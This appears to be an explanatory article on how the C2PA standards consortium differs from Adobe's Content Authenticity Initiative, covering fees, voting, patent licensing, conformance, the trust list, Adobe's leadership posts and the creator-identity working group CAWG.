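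Going back to Photoshop 2026 satisfies the Times but does not rule out labels, since the older version's generative tools may write them too. Removing the metadata afterwards is also a problem, because Adobe tells users in its rules for generative AI, "You must not remove, alter or disable any Content Credentials." A newspaper that followed IPTC's advice to replace incoming records might break this rule whenever a photographer had used Adobe's generative tools.

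The Times's rule concerns one program, not provenance in general, and the newspaper still lets photographers use cameras that sign their pictures. No report of the case identifies a Times photograph that received a wrong label.

Press coverage attributes the labels to Adobe and does not connect the CAI's team with the decision. The labels do depart from what the CAI first promised. In 2019 its founders described an opt-in system, and a few months later Parsons wanted viewers to see the whole chain of changes. The automatic metadata is compulsory, and the details Adobe lists would show that someone used AI but not what it changed. Adobe has not disclosed how it reached the decision, so the CAI's staff, who work for Adobe, may have objected, approved or had no say.

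## How does it differ from a standards body?

C2PA is a standards body and the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) is not. A standards body needs an agreed way of making decisions, rules on patents and copyright, defined rights for its members, and a procedure for publishing and updating specifications. C2PA sets out all four in a contract that every member signs. The CAI has a short membership form and open-source licences for its code. These are enough to promote a standard and give away software, but rival companies could not safely write a standard together on those terms.

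*C2PA & CAWG*, a set of conference slides (Perry and Scouten, 2025), divides the work among three groups. C2PA handles "what and how", meaning what happened to a file and how software records it. CAWG, the working group on creator identity, handles "who". The CAI does "advocacy and education". Scouten works for Adobe, so this division is probably close to Adobe's own view.

| | C2PA | CAI |
|---|---|---|
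| Legal home | Joint Development Foundation, an affiliate of the Linux Foundation | None of its own; Adobe runs it |
| Cost of joining | $35,000, $5,000 or nothing a year, depending on the level | Nothing |
| Who decides | A steering committee of 11 members | Adobe |
| Intellectual property | Royalty-free patent licences from those who write the specification; Creative Commons licence for the text | Open-source licences for Adobe's code |
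| Output | Specifications, a conformance programme and a trust list | Free software, courses and events |
| Size | About 500 members | More than 6,000 claimed, 1,053 listed |

C2PA is still an industry consortium, not a formal international body such as ISO. Its technical working group's tasks include working out how to move the specification to ISO or to W3C, which sets web standards.

C2PA's original charter gave the CAI and Project Origin a formal place, but C2PA's *About* page now mentions them only as part of its history. C2PA has also taken over some of the CAI's language, which probably makes the two harder to tell apart. Its 2025 charter describes its work as "giving creators tools to claim authorship", almost the same words that its 2021 founding press release used for the CAI.

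### Members, fees and votes

The Joint Development Foundation is a non-profit in Washington that gives new standards projects a legal structure and ready-made contracts. It owns C2PA's trademarks and checks that C2PA respects the foundation's non-profit status, but otherwise leaves C2PA to govern itself. Adobe could close the CAI on its own, but closing C2PA would take a vote of the steering committee.

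The Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025) contains the contract that C2PA members sign. A copy dated 29 October 2025, hosted outside C2PA's website, sets three levels of membership. Steering members pay $35,000 a year, up from $27,000 in an earlier edition, and general members pay $5,000. Both must also belong to the Linux Foundation. Contributor members pay nothing. Steering members join by invitation and general members by application, while the contributor level is open (C2PA, 2025).

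In late November 2026, C2PA's membership page listed 11 steering members, 37 general members and about 450 contributors. At full price, their fees would total $570,000 a year, before the Linux Foundation takes 9% for administration. That would not pay for many engineers, so C2PA must depend heavily on its members' staff.

C2PA's steering members are Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the advertising group Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic. Four of C2PA's six founders are still among them, while Arm has become a general member and Intel a contributor. According to C2PA's *News* page, Sony joined the committee in 2022 and Publicis in 2023, before Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and TikTok.

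The New York Times, which helped found the CAI, belongs to C2PA only as a contributor. C2PA also lists "X" as a contributor. If this is the former Twitter, either the company has returned at the free contributor level after withdrawing, or C2PA never removed it from the list.

The steering committee tries to decide by consensus. If it can't, a proposal needs votes from at least 75% of active members, and each member has one vote however many people it sends. When all 11 are active, nine must agree, so any three can block a proposal. Adobe alone can neither pass nor block one.

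Working groups write the specifications under similar rules, except that general members vote too. Contributors can join the groups that the steering committee opens to them and propose text, but they cannot vote when consensus fails. About nine in ten C2PA members are contributors, who have more access to the work than CAI members but hardly more formal power.

### Patents and copyright

Patents are a large part of the reason for having a contract. If a company could write its patented method into a standard and then charge everyone who followed it, its rivals would have good reason to stay away. An earlier edition of the agreement, published by the Joint Development Foundation, put C2PA's technical working group under W3C's royalty-free terms. Under these terms, each participant has to license, free of charge, any patent that others cannot avoid using when they implement the specification.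 The 2025 edition keeps these terms as an option, and C2PA probably still uses them.

A participant can exclude a patent from the promise by giving notice within a fixed period, but it cannot exclude one that its own contribution made essential unless it withdraws the contribution within 30 days. A company that leaves C2PA must still honour the promise for material already in the drafts. The promise binds only members that have joined the working group, so other patent holders have no obligation to license their patents.

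The earlier edition also placed contributions to the specification under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt the text if they give credit.

The CAI's licences have the narrower purpose of letting people use Adobe's code. A company that writes its own software from the specification gets no protection from them and has to rely on C2PA's patent terms.

### One change, from proposal to software

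The handling of identity shows how the organisations divide their work. Early versions of the C2PA specification had a place for the name of the person or organisation behind a file. According to Quinn (2025), the managing director of IPTC, C2PA removed this in version 2.0, released in January 2024. CAWG took up the subject separately. By April 2026 C2PA had published version 2.4, in which it recommends that organisations use CAWG's method to identify themselves.

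Under the 2025 rules, a change of this kind starts in the technical working group. A participant proposes text, and the group adopts it as a draft to work from. When the group thinks the draft is finished, it approves the draft again. This second approval opens a 30-day period in which participants can exclude patents, and the steering committee cannot vote until that period ends. If the committee approves the draft, C2PA's chair publishes it. Spelling corrections and new explanatory examples can skip the wait.

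Members may not disclose unpublished material without permission. Outsiders can read the final specification but usually can't find out who proposed a change, who opposed it or why.

The CAI has no formal part in any of these steps. Its work begins once there is a text to implement, when the team has to add the change to c2pa-rs, the library that Adobe controls. Companies that use the library then have to update their products, while those with their own code implement the change separately. C2PA's charter also calls for the technical working group to oversee at least one open-source implementation so that developers can test whether the specification works, and the CAI's library is an obvious candidate.

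Products may not adopt a change soon after it is published. In July 2026, IPTC listed seven commercial signing products that had passed C2PA's checks and that newsrooms could connect to their own systems. It knew of only one, from Trufo, with built-in support for the identity method it recommends. Cameras can lag further behind, and IPTC noted that Leica and Nikon had released models using older versions of the specification. At IPTC's Toronto summit in April 2026, Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum, a research group, warned that products built on early versions no longer worked with recent checking software.

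### Conformance and the trust list

C2PA's Conformance Program, which opened in June 2025, covers security as well as adherence to the specification. Only devices and programs that pass can get certificates that lead back to C2PA's official trust list.

The programme changed who signs a file. In the 2020 design, a news organisation such as the BBC could sign a file with its own key. Now an approved tool signs the record of what happened to the file, and a publisher that wants its name attached adds a second signature using CAWG's method. IPTC says the publisher's certificate costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year. A publisher can also put its own signing tool through the programme, as IPTC did.

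The CAI's founders expected its members to establish the trust list. The CAI did have a list, and in April 2026 IPTC's checking tool still compared files with it, as well as with IPTC's and C2PA's lists. IPTC called this a "transitional time". As C2PA's list takes over, the CAI loses the last gatekeeping role its founders planned for it.

The list gives C2PA power over which records people believe. In a 2025 study, the World Privacy Forum pointed out that C2PA does not mean to judge whether content is trustworthy, yet has built a system in which certified authorities decide which signals count as fully trusted. The Forum also found that missing C2PA metadata can count against a file. In its 2026 guide, IPTC looked forward to a time when missing metadata would itself suggest that content might not be trustworthy. A photographer with an old phone, or a small developer who can't get a product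 approved, would then look suspicious without having done anything wrong.

The World Privacy Forum did not review the Conformance Program, which had just opened, so its study cannot show whether C2PA admits products fairly.

### Adobe's posts in C2PA

In its March 2025 filing, Adobe reported that it co-chaired C2PA's steering committee and chaired the technical working group. It also had representatives on task forces for user experience and for threats and harms.

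By late 2026 Adobe was less prominent in C2PA's leadership. Andrew Jenks, C2PA's first chair, still held the post when C2PA announced Google's arrival in February 2024, and the October 2025 agreement names him as executive director. In April 2026, IPTC described Dan Dzuban of Sony as the steering committee's current chair. By July, C2PA (2026) listed Clement Wolf as chair. ITIF's *Clement Wolf*, a speaker's page from a Washington think tank, gives his job as director of responsible AI strategy at Google Trust & Safety.

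Adobe may no longer have a co-chair at C2PA. The Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union advertised Andy Parsons, the CAI's leader, as a speaker at an October 2026 event in Tokyo. It listed him as a member of C2PA's steering committee and did not mention a co-chair's post, though the organisers may have shortened his title.

The technical post has been steadier. Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe became the CAI's chief architect in 2019 and was the first-named author of its white paper. ICM Conference's *Leonard Rosenthol*, an undated speaker page, says this work led to him chairing C2PA's technical working group. Rosenthol (2025) announced version 2.2 of the specification that May, and he probably still chairs the group.

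That post matters because C2PA's rules let the chair of each group judge whether it has reached consensus, defined as general agreement without "sustained opposition". An Adobe employee therefore probably decides when the engineers have agreed, and a Google employee does the same for the steering committee. Neither can override a formal vote. A working-group participant can appeal to the steering committee, but only over errors of procedure.

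Adobe has much less control over C2PA than over the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI). Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon also have seats at C2PA. All four offer image generators that compete with Adobe's Firefly, and they have no obvious reason to let Adobe shape the standard in its own favour. Google also supplied a co-chair for the task force that prepared the Conformance Program, according to the CAI's account of the 2025 summit.

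Rivalry between the large companies is a weaker protection when they want the same thing. If they all preferred a rule that was cheap for them but risky for an anonymous filmmaker, competition would not stop it. Technology companies hold most of the seats on the steering committee. The BBC is the only news organisation on it, although Dzuban told the Toronto summit that the news industry was "the spiritual core of C2PA". No human-rights or privacy group has a seat. WITNESS is a general member, so it can vote in working groups but not on whether to publish the result.

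### CAWG, a second handover

The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) also writes specifications, and it has gradually moved away from Adobe, much as the CAI's own specification work did in 2021. In March 2024, a participant in a W3C mailing list described CAWG as a group led by Adobe's Eric Scouten. In reply, Rosenthol (2024) said C2PA wanted to encourage other groups to build extensions to its specification, and gave the PDF Association as another example. At the time, CAWG worked under the Community Specification License, a ready-made set of rules for writing specifications together online.

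In March 2025 CAWG left Adobe and became part of the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), which develops technology for digital identity. DIF presented the group as a joint effort with another identity organisation, the Trust Over IP Foundation. Adobe's Scouten is still among the chairs listed on DIF's *Creator Assertions* page. Participants have to be DIF members.

In October 2026, it was announced that CAWG would move again, to the Joint Development Foundation, and be renamed the Coalition for Creator Claims and Attribution (C3A). It would then share a legal home with C2PA but remain a separate organisation.

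CAWG's specifications cover subjects that C2PA has left out. One lets creators and publishers attach a verified identity to a file. Another holds captions, rights and similar information. A third lets creators and publishers state whether AI companies may use their work for training. An EU consultation attributed the third to C2PA, which replied that the subject was outside its scope and that other groups were free to build on its specification (C2PA, 2026). The European Commission has been assessing the CAWG specification as one possible way for creators to opt out of AI training.

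This division keeps C2PA's specification narrower, but it makes more work for publishers. Bruce MacCormack, who chairs IPTC's provenance committee, told the Toronto summit that "C2PA alone is insufficient" and that toolmakers also needed to support CAWG's identity method. Jeremy Lockhorn of the American Association of Advertising Agencies wanted a single standard that his industry could "implement once". He complained that neither C2PA nor CAWG specified which metadata an advertisement should contain.
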